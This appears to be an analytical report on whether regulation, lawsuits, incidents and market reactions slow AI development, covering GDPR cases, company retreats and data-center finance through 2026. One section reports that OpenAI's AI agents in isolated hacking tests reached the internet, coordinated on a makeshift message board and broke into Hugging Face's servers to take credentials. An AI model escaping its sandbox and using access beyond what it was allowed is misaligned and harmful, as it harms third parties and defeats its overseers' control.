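There is clearer evidence that European regulators have delayed individual AI products and uses of data than that they have reduced AI investment. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes most of the cases below, and Bertomeu and colleagues give the date for Google's chatbot Bard.

| Company or product | What it had to do without | Length | Result |
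|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Users in Italy | Four weeks in 2023 | OpenAI changed its notices and age checks |
| Google Bard | Users in the EU | Almost four months in 2023 | Launched on July 13 |
| Meta | Training on public posts by Europeans | Nearly a year, from June 2024 | Resumed with more safeguards |
| Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's xAI | Training on EU users' posts on X | Permanent, since 2024 | X settled the case |
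| DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot | Users in Italy | Still blocked in March 2026 | No agreement |

The Meta and Grok cases affected training as well as deployment. Ireland's regulator persuaded Meta to pause training on European users' posts and took X to court over Grok. Both companies could still train on data from other places, so losing the posts may have made their models slightly worse at European languages or topics without delaying them. Google's reasons for holding back Bard are harder to establish, because translation and local testing can also delay a launch.

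Formal penalties have had even less effect. Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, ABC News reported in *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds alone, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). By then, no other European data protection authority had issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, although several had opened investigations in 2023.

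The investigations did change products. Within weeks of the Italian order, and long before any fine, OpenAI added an age check and let people refuse to have their data used for training. Regulators can therefore get substantial concessions from a company that wants to return to a market quickly, but they have less influence over one with nothing to lose there. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) notes that Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, ignored European fines because it had no office or assets in the EU.

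### Lawsuits, investigations and state laws in 2026

American officials put more legal pressure on AI developers in the second half of 2026. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over a July break-in by the company's AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. OpenAI's work continued after the suit, and eight days later it published protein designs from its GPT-6.2 model. A court order or settlement could later require OpenAI to change how it tests its agents, but civil cases of this size often take years.

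The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CBS News, it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

Anthropic told Axios that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It still released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5.2, on November 9. The investigation may have taken up lawyers' and executives' time. It may also have delayed the release, but no public information suggests that it did.

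By contrast, the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to take two models offline for a few weeks. Investigations can slow AI development only if they end in orders like that one, or if companies change their plans to avoid one.

State laws have so far mainly required disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law adds paperwork, but developers don't need the state's approval to release a model. By contrast, a town can block data center construction by refusing a permit or adopting a moratorium.

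Developers would rather have one federal law than many state ones, and have asked Congress to override state laws, which is called preemption. The Senate rejected one version in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only after persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

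The dispute has not delayed any model, since neither bill is law. The effect of preemption would depend on how strict the federal law is. A weak law would stop states from imposing stricter rules, while a strict one would give officials a power over new models that California's disclosure law does not.

### Whether regulation follows public anger

In July 2026, the EU delayed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, even though concern about AI had been rising in several member states. The requirements were due to begin on August 2. An amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review.

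The same amendment banned apps that use AI to undress people in photographs. The ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, little more than four months after the amendment took effect. So lawmakers were still willing to restrict AI. They moved quickly against a product with obvious victims and few defenders, but gave businesses more time to meet broad duties that many would have found expensive.

Research on earlier disputes supports this distinction. Pi and colleagues studied 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those who build, use or regulate AI. The demands were more likely to succeed when the harm was tangible, people could tell who had caused it, and the institution had an alternative to the system. British students, for example, forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their exam grades. Many successes were partial or temporary, and companies often conceded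 part of what people wanted and delayed the rest. Because the researchers chose well-documented cases, the study can't show how often such campaigns succeed, but it helps explain why general unease about AI leads to so few laws.

Organized interests can also outweigh a large but unfocused majority. Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but few vote on that basis, and Congress had passed no general law to slow it by the end of November 2026. Officials who expect AI to bring growth or military advantage have reasons to delay regulation. They may also delay because rules are hard to write, and outside observers would find it hard to tell which reason applies.

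Some of the strongest demands for legislation in 2026 came from the AI industry. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

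In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes requiring developers to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The waiting period could slow AI more than anything regulators have done so far. If a developer would otherwise produce one much stronger model a year, and could do nothing useful during the wait, the time between models would grow from 12 months to 14 or 15. In practice, the developer could use the wait to build data centers, collect data or run experiments with older models, so the delay should be shorter.

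Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies want rules that will protect them from competitors. The evidence on the GDPR makes this a reasonable concern, since expensive rules can favor large companies even when nobody designed them to. That evidence doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, and a waiting period that applies only to much stronger models would fall mainly on the companies asking for it.

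If Congress adopts such a plan, it will be hard to tell how much of the slowdown came from a backlash. Public concern might persuade legislators to vote for it, while the developers' support would make it easier to pass and probably shape its terms. The developers may also support it to prevent harsher laws that they expect an angry public to demand.

### Dependence on AI as an obstacle to restraint

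A government that wants to restrain AI may find it harder the longer it waits. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists growing dependence on AI as one way governments could lose the ability to do so. As companies and public services rely more on AI systems, restricting those systems becomes more expensive and more people will object. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors strict limits on advanced AI, rates this dependence as difficult to reverse. It would also make the political influence of AI companies harder to resist.

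When Italy lost access to ChatGPT, the product was only four months old and often made mistakes. People still looked for workarounds on the first working day, and a deputy prime minister soon sided with them. In 2026 AI can do far more and many more people use it, so a similar suspension would be much more disruptive.

However, people can depend on a technology and still insist on controlling it. Most countries license drivers and test medicines, even though people rely on cars and drugs. American opinion on AI fits this pattern so far, since concern has not fallen as more people have started using it.

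The disruption also depends on what a government restricts. Barnett's proposal would ban training runs above a set amount of computing but let people keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous. A hospital that relied on such a model from 2026 could keep using it. Its dependence would be a strong reason to oppose a shutdown like Italy's, but a much weaker reason to oppose a limit on training the next model.

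That reply is less convincing for companies whose business plans assume steady improvement, and for investors who have paid for that improvement, because a training limit would hurt them even if every current product stayed available. Barnett also considers some technical changes more permanent than dependence. More efficient training methods, for instance, could let developers build dangerous models with too little computing for a government to detect, and nobody can make researchers forget methods they already know. On this view, a late backlash could have enough public support to pass a law and still fail to restrain AI.

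## News coverage and incidents: when companies pull back

Accidents and protests have led companies to drop AI products and contracts, but rivals have usually carried on, and some of the companies that pulled back later returned. Google left a Pentagon project in 2018, and other contractors took over the work. General Motors closed its Cruise robotaxi business 14 months after an accident in San Francisco, while Waymo kept growing in the same city. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then held back some of its training for several weeks, at least partly because of what its own tests had found.

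### From an incident to a decision

An incident usually slows a company only after someone discloses it, journalists cover it, and customers, staff or regulators react so strongly that continuing would harm the company more than stopping. A company can also stop as soon as its own engineers find a problem.

Companies seldom disclose AI incidents to their investors. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported only 33 (1.7%). For half of the incidents, the filings did not mention even the type of risk, before or after the incident. This does not necessarily break any rule, because a company has to report only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one bad chatbot answer hardly matters to a company of Alphabet's size. The count excludes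 disclosures in blog posts and press statements.

*Beyond the spike* tracked 510 incidents at retailers through news reports, social media and consumer attitudes. Most of the incidents faded, but some grew into crises that hurt the retailer's reputation and finances.

It is hard to tell whether a company is reacting to an incident or to the coverage, because worse incidents attract more coverage. One way to separate the two is to find something that changes the coverage but not the harm. The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg found that the US government was less likely to send relief after a natural disaster if the Olympics left less airtime to cover it. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a similar test by Christensen and colleagues, who found that injuries in American mines fell after mine owners had to include their safety records in their financial reports, even though the records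 were already public elsewhere.

For a single AI company, the order of events is often the best evidence of whether news coverage prompted a decision, because a decision made before the story broke can't have been a response to it.

### Google and military work

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. The press revealed the company's role in March 2018. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and about a dozen resigned. On June 1 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

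Google had worked on Maven for months without any sign of reconsidering, so publicity and the staff's reaction to it almost certainly caused the company to leave. Leaving also cost Google little, because the contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at that stage and Google could let it expire, whereas AI researchers who quit would have been hard to replace.

The Pentagon kept Maven going with other contractors, including Palantir. In December 2022 Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, less than seven years after making it.

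Employees had much less success against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021. According to Pi and colleagues, the contract prevents Google from withdrawing its services. In 2024 Google fired about 50 employees over protests against the contract. Companies that have learned from Maven, and their customers, can therefore protect a contract from staff opposition before anyone objects.

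### Facial recognition and the police

In June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, three large companies stepped back from facial recognition within four days. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon banned police use of its system for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law governed it.

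These decisions are an unusually clear case of companies responding to public pressure rather than to an incident of their own. The public mood about policing changed in 2020, but the technology had not failed in any new way. Researchers had shown years earlier that such systems made more errors on women with darker skin. Allmendinger and colleagues note that providers narrowed those gaps after an audit made them public, but the providers had still kept their products on the market.

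The pauses probably did little to reduce police use of facial recognition, because specialist suppliers already served much of that market. Clearview AI, for example, kept selling to the police. Amazon and Microsoft gave up a small line of business that was damaging their reputations, which is much easier than giving up a main product.

Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois.

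### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped its self-driving tests in every city, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there eight days later. The company resumed testing on public roads in Pittsburgh that December. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) cites the case as an example of a company suspending a system in one place and continuing it in another.

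In December 2020 Uber handed its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. The unit had been losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the pandemic had cut Uber's income from rides. The accident had stopped Uber's testing on public roads for about nine months, but these financial pressures explain its exit at least as well as the accident does.

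On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Pi and colleagues note that Cruise left out the dragging when it first reported the accident to California regulators. On October 24 the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles.

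In December 2024, General Motors ended the robotaxi program at its subsidiary Cruise, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. GM blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

Much of that competition came from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which faced the same regulators and the same public in San Francisco. Some residents were openly hostile, and in February 2024 a crowd set fire to a Waymo car in Chinatown. Waymo's paid rides across its cities still tripled, from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 150,000 a week that October.

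The contrast with Waymo suggests that Cruise's own conduct and costs did more to bring it down than general hostility to robotaxis, which should have hurt Waymo too. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo had been developing its cars for longer and may have had a better product. Cruise's closure may even have helped Waymo by removing a competitor. Uber, which once tried to build its own robotaxis, now offers rides in Waymo's.

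### Effects on share prices

Event studies estimate how investors react to news by comparing a stock's return around the time of the news with the return expected without it. The difference is called the abnormal return.

*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports the largest estimate for AI incidents, an average short-term abnormal return of −21.04%, but it has the smallest sample, five American companies. One very large loss could produce that average. For example, if four of the companies lost 5% each and the fifth lost 85%, the average loss would be 21%. Shares in the financial industry as a whole lost only 0.13% over three days.

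Research on hacking and data breaches gives another reason for caution. Share prices swing more than usual around bad news, and companies' shares tend to move together, so a simple test can mistake chance for an effect. After correcting for both problems, *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* found no significant market-wide abnormal returns around incidents from 2012 to 2022. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a finding by Jiang and colleagues that shares react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk.

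A larger study, *The Social Risks of Generative AI* (Ceccarelli and Wang, 2026), looks at the fear of incidents rather than actual incidents. It covers listed American companies outside the technology sector around the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and uses their environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings to measure how well each company managed social risks such as privacy breaches. From one trading day before the release to ten days after it, the lowest-rated fifth of companies had abnormal returns of −2.9%, while the highest-rated fifth had about +1.0%.

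The gap was larger among companies more exposed to AI, and it came mainly from the social part of the ratings, especially privacy and data security. Analysts did not change their earnings forecasts for low-rated companies relative to high-rated ones, but insurance against a steep fall in the low-rated companies' shares became relatively more expensive. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had begun to demand a higher return for the risk of an AI scandal. They found a similar pattern after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023.

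The result is less certain because, on the day ChatGPT was released, the chair of the Federal Reserve signaled slower interest rate rises and the stock market jumped. This may have affected low-rated and high-rated companies differently. The penalty also didn't last. In 2023 and 2024, a portfolio that bought the lowest-rated companies with high AI exposure and bet against the highest-rated ones gained about 55%. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this gain as the reward for bearing the risk. Whatever the reason, companies whose shares do that well have little reason to use less AI.

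None of these studies measures how an incident affects a leading AI developer. Ceccarelli and Wang excluded technology companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded in the years the study covered.

### Why organizations abandon AI systems

Chappidi and Singh found 91 abandoned systems from 2016 to 2025 in a database of AI controversies. Public pressure contributed to about half of these abandonments, while cost contributed to very few. They also surveyed people who work on AI, who described 12 systems their organizations had abandoned. Most cases had more than one cause.

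| Contributing reason | Database (91 cases) | Survey (12 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Public pressure or other feedback | 45–48 | 6 |
| Legal concerns | 37–38 | 1 |
| Technical problems, including poor performance | 23–26 | 11 |
| Priorities and politics inside the organization | 3–10 | 8 |
| Cost and other limits on resources | 4 | 6 |

The ranges reflect small inconsistencies in the study's counts. The much larger gap between the columns comes from how Chappidi and Singh found the cases. A database of controversies mostly contains systems that were already in use and had upset someone, while most of the projects in the survey ended before release. "Feedback" in the survey could also have come from a client or colleague who disliked the product.

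The reason an organization gives for pulling back may also differ from its actual reason. Critics attacked Alpaca, a Stanford language model, for producing misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it online.

Abandonment is rare even among controversial systems. The 91 cases are about 4% of the 2,109 entries in the database, though some entries may not record what eventually happened to the system. Chappidi and Singh also excluded many apparent retreats because the system had come back or had only lost a feature. The recruitment company HireVue, for example, removed facial analysis from its screening software but kept the rest.

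Some quick retreats fit Pi and colleagues' finding that demands succeed more often when the harm is tangible and the institution has an alternative. An American eating disorder charity shut down its chatbot, and Stanford dropped an algorithm for allocating COVID-19 vaccines, in the same year that people first objected. The 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs was widely publicized but achieved little. It warned of future harm and asked companies to stop their main business, which makes frontier research much harder to stop than a charity's chatbot.

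### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face interrupted frontier research. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, using computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on difficult tasks got online, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and searched other companies' systems for solutions. By July 12 they had taken over parts of Hugging Face's servers and obtained passwords and other credentials.

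Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, and the company disclosed its involvement two days later. An internal team had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the company did not grasp how serious they were.

OpenAI started shutting down the hacking tests on July 19, before publicity about its role could have caused that first step. The reasons for the longer slowdown are more mixed. On August 7 the company said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the break-in, had "critical" hacking abilities. Its safety policy required it to slow development in that case, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity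 risks* (2026) reports that members of Congress were pushing an "AI Kill Switch" bill at the time.

OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training fits a safety response better than a response to public backlash, because it affected internal training that the public could not see, while work on customer products continued. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, though a company in that position would rather appear careful than pressured into acting.

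OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "delays to frontier research". For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). That was 40 days after the security alert, so the run lost at most about six weeks. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and on September 1 it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

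OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring will add about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, for as long as the monitoring continues. If a developer's capacity doubles every seven months, needing 20% more computing for the same work would put the developer a little less than two months behind. The delay would not grow unless monitoring took a larger share of computing. OpenAI's actual delay should be smaller, because the 20% applies to only part of its computing.

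OpenAI remained among the leading AI developers after the interruption. In November, Epoch AI rated GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Anthropic's best model. California's lawsuit over the break-in could still add to OpenAI's costs.

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did not join the pause. In mid-August it said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Meta had disclosed a break-in by one of its models that month, so it also had a reason to pause. When one developer pauses and the others keep training, the field loses less time than that developer does.

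## How a backlash reaches the funding of AI

AI shares fell steeply after the American elections of November 3, 2026, but by December 4 no major AI developer had announced a budget cut and blamed it on public opposition to AI. Smaller companies that borrow heavily to build data centers are in more danger than the major developers. Their lenders were already nervous about debt and interest rates, so the elections made an existing funding problem worse.

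### Where the money comes from

Opposition can lower the profit investors expect from AI, raise the return lenders demand, or delay a building while its owner keeps paying for it. Which of these matters most depends on where the money comes from.

The largest technology companies can spend profits from other businesses, such as advertising, without a lender's approval, so opposition affects that spending mainly by making new data centers look less profitable. But their debts are rising, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026).

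Neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that specialize in renting out AI computing, depend much more on lenders. A lender earns nothing extra if AI succeeds spectacularly, but can lose a lot if a data center opens too late to cover its debts. On November 5 the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record of almost 12.7% a year, or about $1.27 million for every $10 million of debt, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The elections explain only part of the record, because investors had been selling the bonds of CoreWeave and similar companies for weeks over interest rates and debt levels, according to *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America's AI Boom*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

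Many AI developers rent their data centers. Oracle and other partners, for instance, build and own much of what OpenAI uses. The terms of the lease determine who pays for a delay. If rent is due from a fixed date, the tenant pays for an empty building, but if it is due only once the building works, the landlord and its lenders go without income.

AI developers that don't yet earn enough to cover their costs raise money by selling shares, either privately to venture capital funds and other large investors or on the stock market. At a lower valuation, a developer has to sell more of the company to raise the same amount, though the difference can be small. OpenAI recently lowered the valuation it was seeking from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. To raise $20 billion, it would have to sell about 1.4% of the company at the higher valuation and 1.6% at the lower one. A developer would be hurt far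 more if investors refused to buy its shares at all.

Chip suppliers also fund AI companies. Nvidia has invested billions of dollars in companies that buy its chips, including CoreWeave and Nebius, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026). Critics call this circular financing, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company is financing genuine demand. If public opposition reduced data center construction, Nvidia would sell fewer chips and have less cash to invest in its customers, who would then find it harder to buy chips.

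State governments help fund AI through tax breaks, which elected officials can vote to end. Over the past two years, Republicans in Georgia blocked attempts to pause the state's tax breaks for data centers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Losing a tax break would make a project more expensive but would not stop a company from building it.

### Project Jupiter and the cost of a year's delay

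In September 2026 Oracle sent a force majeure notice to the developer of Project Jupiter, the $165 billion New Mexico data center campus where it is the tenant. Force majeure clauses excuse a party from an obligation when events outside its control, such as government action or a late permit, interfere. Oracle wanted to put off payments if the campus missed its planned 2028 opening, not to leave the project, according to Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Slides To Early August Levels*. The developer, a unit of the investment company Blue Owl Capital, could then go without rent for up to three years, Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* reported.

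About 20 banks had lent $18 billion to the project. At an assumed interest rate of 7%, about two points more than the US government was paying to borrow for ten years, a year without rent would cost the developer $1.26 billion in interest. Adding that sum to the loan and repaying everything over a 15-year lease would raise the developer's yearly payments by 7%, or roughly $140 million.

The delay would be much more expensive if the chips had already arrived. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, says data center hardware needs updating every three to five years, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters' view of data centres*. If the tenant had bought $20 billion of chips with a useful life of five years, the chips would lose $4 billion of their value during a year in storage, and financing them at 7% would cost another $1.4 billion. The idle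 chips would cost about four times as much as the idle building. A tenant with enough warning can avoid most of this cost by ordering later or installing the chips elsewhere, which is easier while computing power is scarce.

Higher interest rates can eventually cost more than the delay. Jupiter's debt was trading below 90 cents on the dollar. An investor who pays 90 cents for a four-year loan with 7% interest earns about 10% a year, and would want a similar return on a new loan with the same risk. Three extra percentage points of interest on $18 billion would add $540 million a year, and in less than two and a half years the total would exceed the cost of a one-year delay.

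Public opposition is only partly responsible for Jupiter's trouble. Residents and environmental groups objected to the campus's water use and emissions, and in August the New Mexico Supreme Court paused proceedings on two of its authorizations. The court rejected the challenges and lifted the pauses in September, the week before news of Oracle's notice. The official hearing the air permit case had also withdrawn after environmental groups asked for his removal, so the state needed a replacement. But the developer was also switching its power supply from a gas plant to fuel cells, and Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, attributes the notice to energy delays. The discount on the debt may partly reflect doubts about Oracle, whose shares had lost more than 55% in a year.

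### The market fall of November 5

Shares in general rose on Wednesday, November 4, once the election results were known, but CoreWeave lost nearly 10% and the data center operator Applied Digital almost 7%. On Thursday the selling spread to most of the technology industry. By midday the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, was down more than 5% and Morgan Stanley's index of neoclouds was down 12%, according to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site. The 12% figure is plausible, since CoreWeave closed down 10% and Nebius down 15%.

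The often-quoted loss of $3 trillion is also a midday figure. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, applied it to the whole Nasdaq. At the close, the Nasdaq 100, which covers the exchange's largest companies, had lost $2.5 trillion.

| Date | Nasdaq Composite | Chip companies | Nvidia | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 5 | −5.5% | −12.3% | −9.3% | Calls to restrict data centers after the elections |
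| November 6 | +1.1% | +4.2% | +2.8% | Investors buy after the fall |
| November 23 | +6.5% | Not given | +31.5% | Huang returns to Nvidia |
| December 4 | −2.4% | −6.4% | Not given | OpenAI behind its revenue targets |

Friday's rebound recovered about 30% of the chip companies' loss and less than a fifth of the Nasdaq's. Markets elsewhere were still reacting to the news, and Japan's and South Korea's main indexes each fell about 6% that day, according to Business Standard's *Wall Street rebounds as chip stocks rally after heavy AI-related selloff*.

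The next big fall and recovery had much more to do with Nvidia. Huang resigned on November 12 over a personal scandal that had raised questions about Chinese espionage, and the board reinstated him on November 23 with President Trump's encouragement. Nvidia's shares fell from $162.85 to $125.53 in the week to November 20. They closed at $165.05 on the day he came back, according to City News Service's *Nvidia Surges 31% as Huang Returns, Promises to Be a Better CEO*. Troise (2026) reported in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* that the week of his return was Wall Street's best in more than a year.

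That recovery did not reverse the losses of November 5. On December 4 the Nasdaq fell 2.4% to 24,187, half a percent below its level after the November 5 fall and about 6% below its level before it. The December drop followed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was missing its internal revenue targets, according to dpa-AFX's *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street*. Huang had also faced hostile questions in the Senate. Neither the report nor the questions concerned opposition to data centers.

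### How much of the fall came from the elections

The first step in an event study would be to estimate how much of the news investors already expected. The Nasdaq closed on November 5 nearly 12% below its October 6 record, but it was already down about 7% before that day. *Nasdaq rebounds but posts fourth straight weekly decline* (2026) traces the trouble to August, when the interest rate on long-term US government debt jumped. Doubts about whether AI would earn back its costs also came before the vote.

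Some of the earlier fall may have been a response to opposition, since many people in the industry expected construction to slow. Suppose investors had seen a 40% chance of a result this bad for data centers and expected it to cut the value of chip companies by 20%. Each $100 of value would have fallen by $8 before the vote and by another $12 afterwards. The fall after an election therefore reflects only what investors had not already priced in, which can be smaller than the full effect. The surprise was probably large here, because Democrats who had promised to pause data centers won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Ohio in some of the biggest upsets of the night.

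Oddly, though, the worst losses came on Thursday, more than a day after the results. Investors may have needed time to work out what new governors could do. They also had more news that day. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, said the state would pass new laws to protect communities from data centers, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's leaders were discussing what the results meant for the company. Both followed from the elections, so it seems fair to include their effect.

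Some of Nvidia's 9.3% loss could be a reaction to unrelated news about Huang. On the same day, November 5, the chairmen of three House committees asked him for a closed-door briefing about the espionage concerns, according to Heffernan's *AI Is Still a Buy*, an investor's note that recommends AI shares. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a two-week scandal, which means it began before the vote.

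When Huang resigned a week later, shares of Nvidia's rivals rose in early trading, AMD's by 2% and Broadcom's by 5%, presumably because investors thought a weaker Nvidia would help them. On November 5, by contrast, AMD fell 17%, far more than Nvidia did. An expected drop in data center construction would explain that fall much more easily than a scandal at Nvidia would.

Interest rates don't explain the fall either. After Thursday's selling, the rate on ten-year US government debt dropped to its lowest level in about two months, and falling rates normally help technology shares. High rates may still have made the market more fragile by leaving neoclouds with expensive debt. Some investors who had borrowed to buy AI shares also had to sell when prices dropped, which can push prices below what the news alone would justify.

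The elections were probably the main cause of the fall on November 5, and existing doubts about AI probably made it larger. It's much harder to say how much of the loss lasted. Event studies use a short window because every extra day brings other news, and within three weeks Nvidia had lost and regained its chief executive. Analysts also usually compare a company with the market as a whole, but on November 5 AI companies were pulling the whole market down, so subtracting the market's loss would remove part of the effect they want to measure.

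### What banks and investors expected

Analysts quickly estimated how much construction the new governors might affect. Most of their figures measure the capacity that a pause could affect, not the capacity they expected the country to lose.

| Who made the estimate | Estimate | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| UBS | Pauses could threaten about 30% of US capacity due in 2028 | Bank with investing clients |
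| Goldman Sachs | About 45% of planned capacity is in states likely to add limits | Bank with investing clients |
| Brad Gerstner, venture capitalist | 25% to 35% of 2027 construction could be at risk | Invests in AI companies |
| Dan Ives, stock analyst | At least 10% of planned AI data centers will be dropped | Usually recommends technology shares |

Veja's *A ressaca eleitoral que ameaça os planos bilionários da OpenAI* reports Goldman's figure, which is close to Cleanview's 41% and also includes speculative projects.

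UBS's estimate is more useful because it concerns a single year. The exposed 30% of planned additions in 2028 is about 19 gigawatts, based on SemiAnalysis' forecast. If pauses delayed half of the exposed projects past 2028, additions that year would be 15% lower than planned, though many of the delayed projects could still open in 2029.

Gerstner's estimate looks too high, because most of the capacity due in 2027 is already under construction and therefore fairly safe from moratoriums. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution expects little change for Georgia projects that are already zoned or under construction. Gerstner was speaking late on election night, before anyone could have checked individual projects.

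Commercial interests could bias these estimates in either direction. Banks earn fees by arranging loans and share sales for AI companies, which gives them a reason to keep investors confident, so a warning from a bank deserves some weight. But AI investors have a reason to emphasize the damage, because the threat of lost growth is a strong argument against a pause.

Ives's forecast shows how limited the pessimism was. He now expected spending growth to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029, and up to 20% of planned projects to face a much longer approval process. But he still thought the large technology companies would easily spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. He was predicting that growth would slow after 2027, from a much higher level of spending than in 2026.

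### Budgets and funding rounds since the elections

OpenAI came closest to linking a change of plans to the vote. By the morning after it, OpenAI's senior leaders were discussing whether they would have to lower expectations for data center capacity in 2027, according to one person familiar with the conversation quoted by the *Wall Street Journal*. Two days later its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would press ahead with its American expansion, according to *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* in The Indian Express.

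These reports are compatible. OpenAI could keep spending as planned and still receive less computing power in 2027 because its partners' buildings open late. Friar was also trying to raise money at the time, which gave her good reason to sound confident.

The company did change how it deals with towns. On November 5 it promised to stop using nondisclosure agreements with public officials when discussing new sites, and to show residents its construction plans. It had been working on these policies since August, so the elections may have affected when it announced them but not the decision to adopt them.

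OpenAI's fundraising had become harder before the vote. According to Veja, by November 6 it had raised $11 billion in the first part of a round and had cut its overall target from at least $30 billion to no more than $20 billion. The lower valuation was public by October 22. Investors' doubts about AI profits therefore explain the difficulty better than the elections do, although some investors may already have been worried about opposition in October. Friar denied that OpenAI had scaled back its ambitions and said its business had grown 70% in one quarter.

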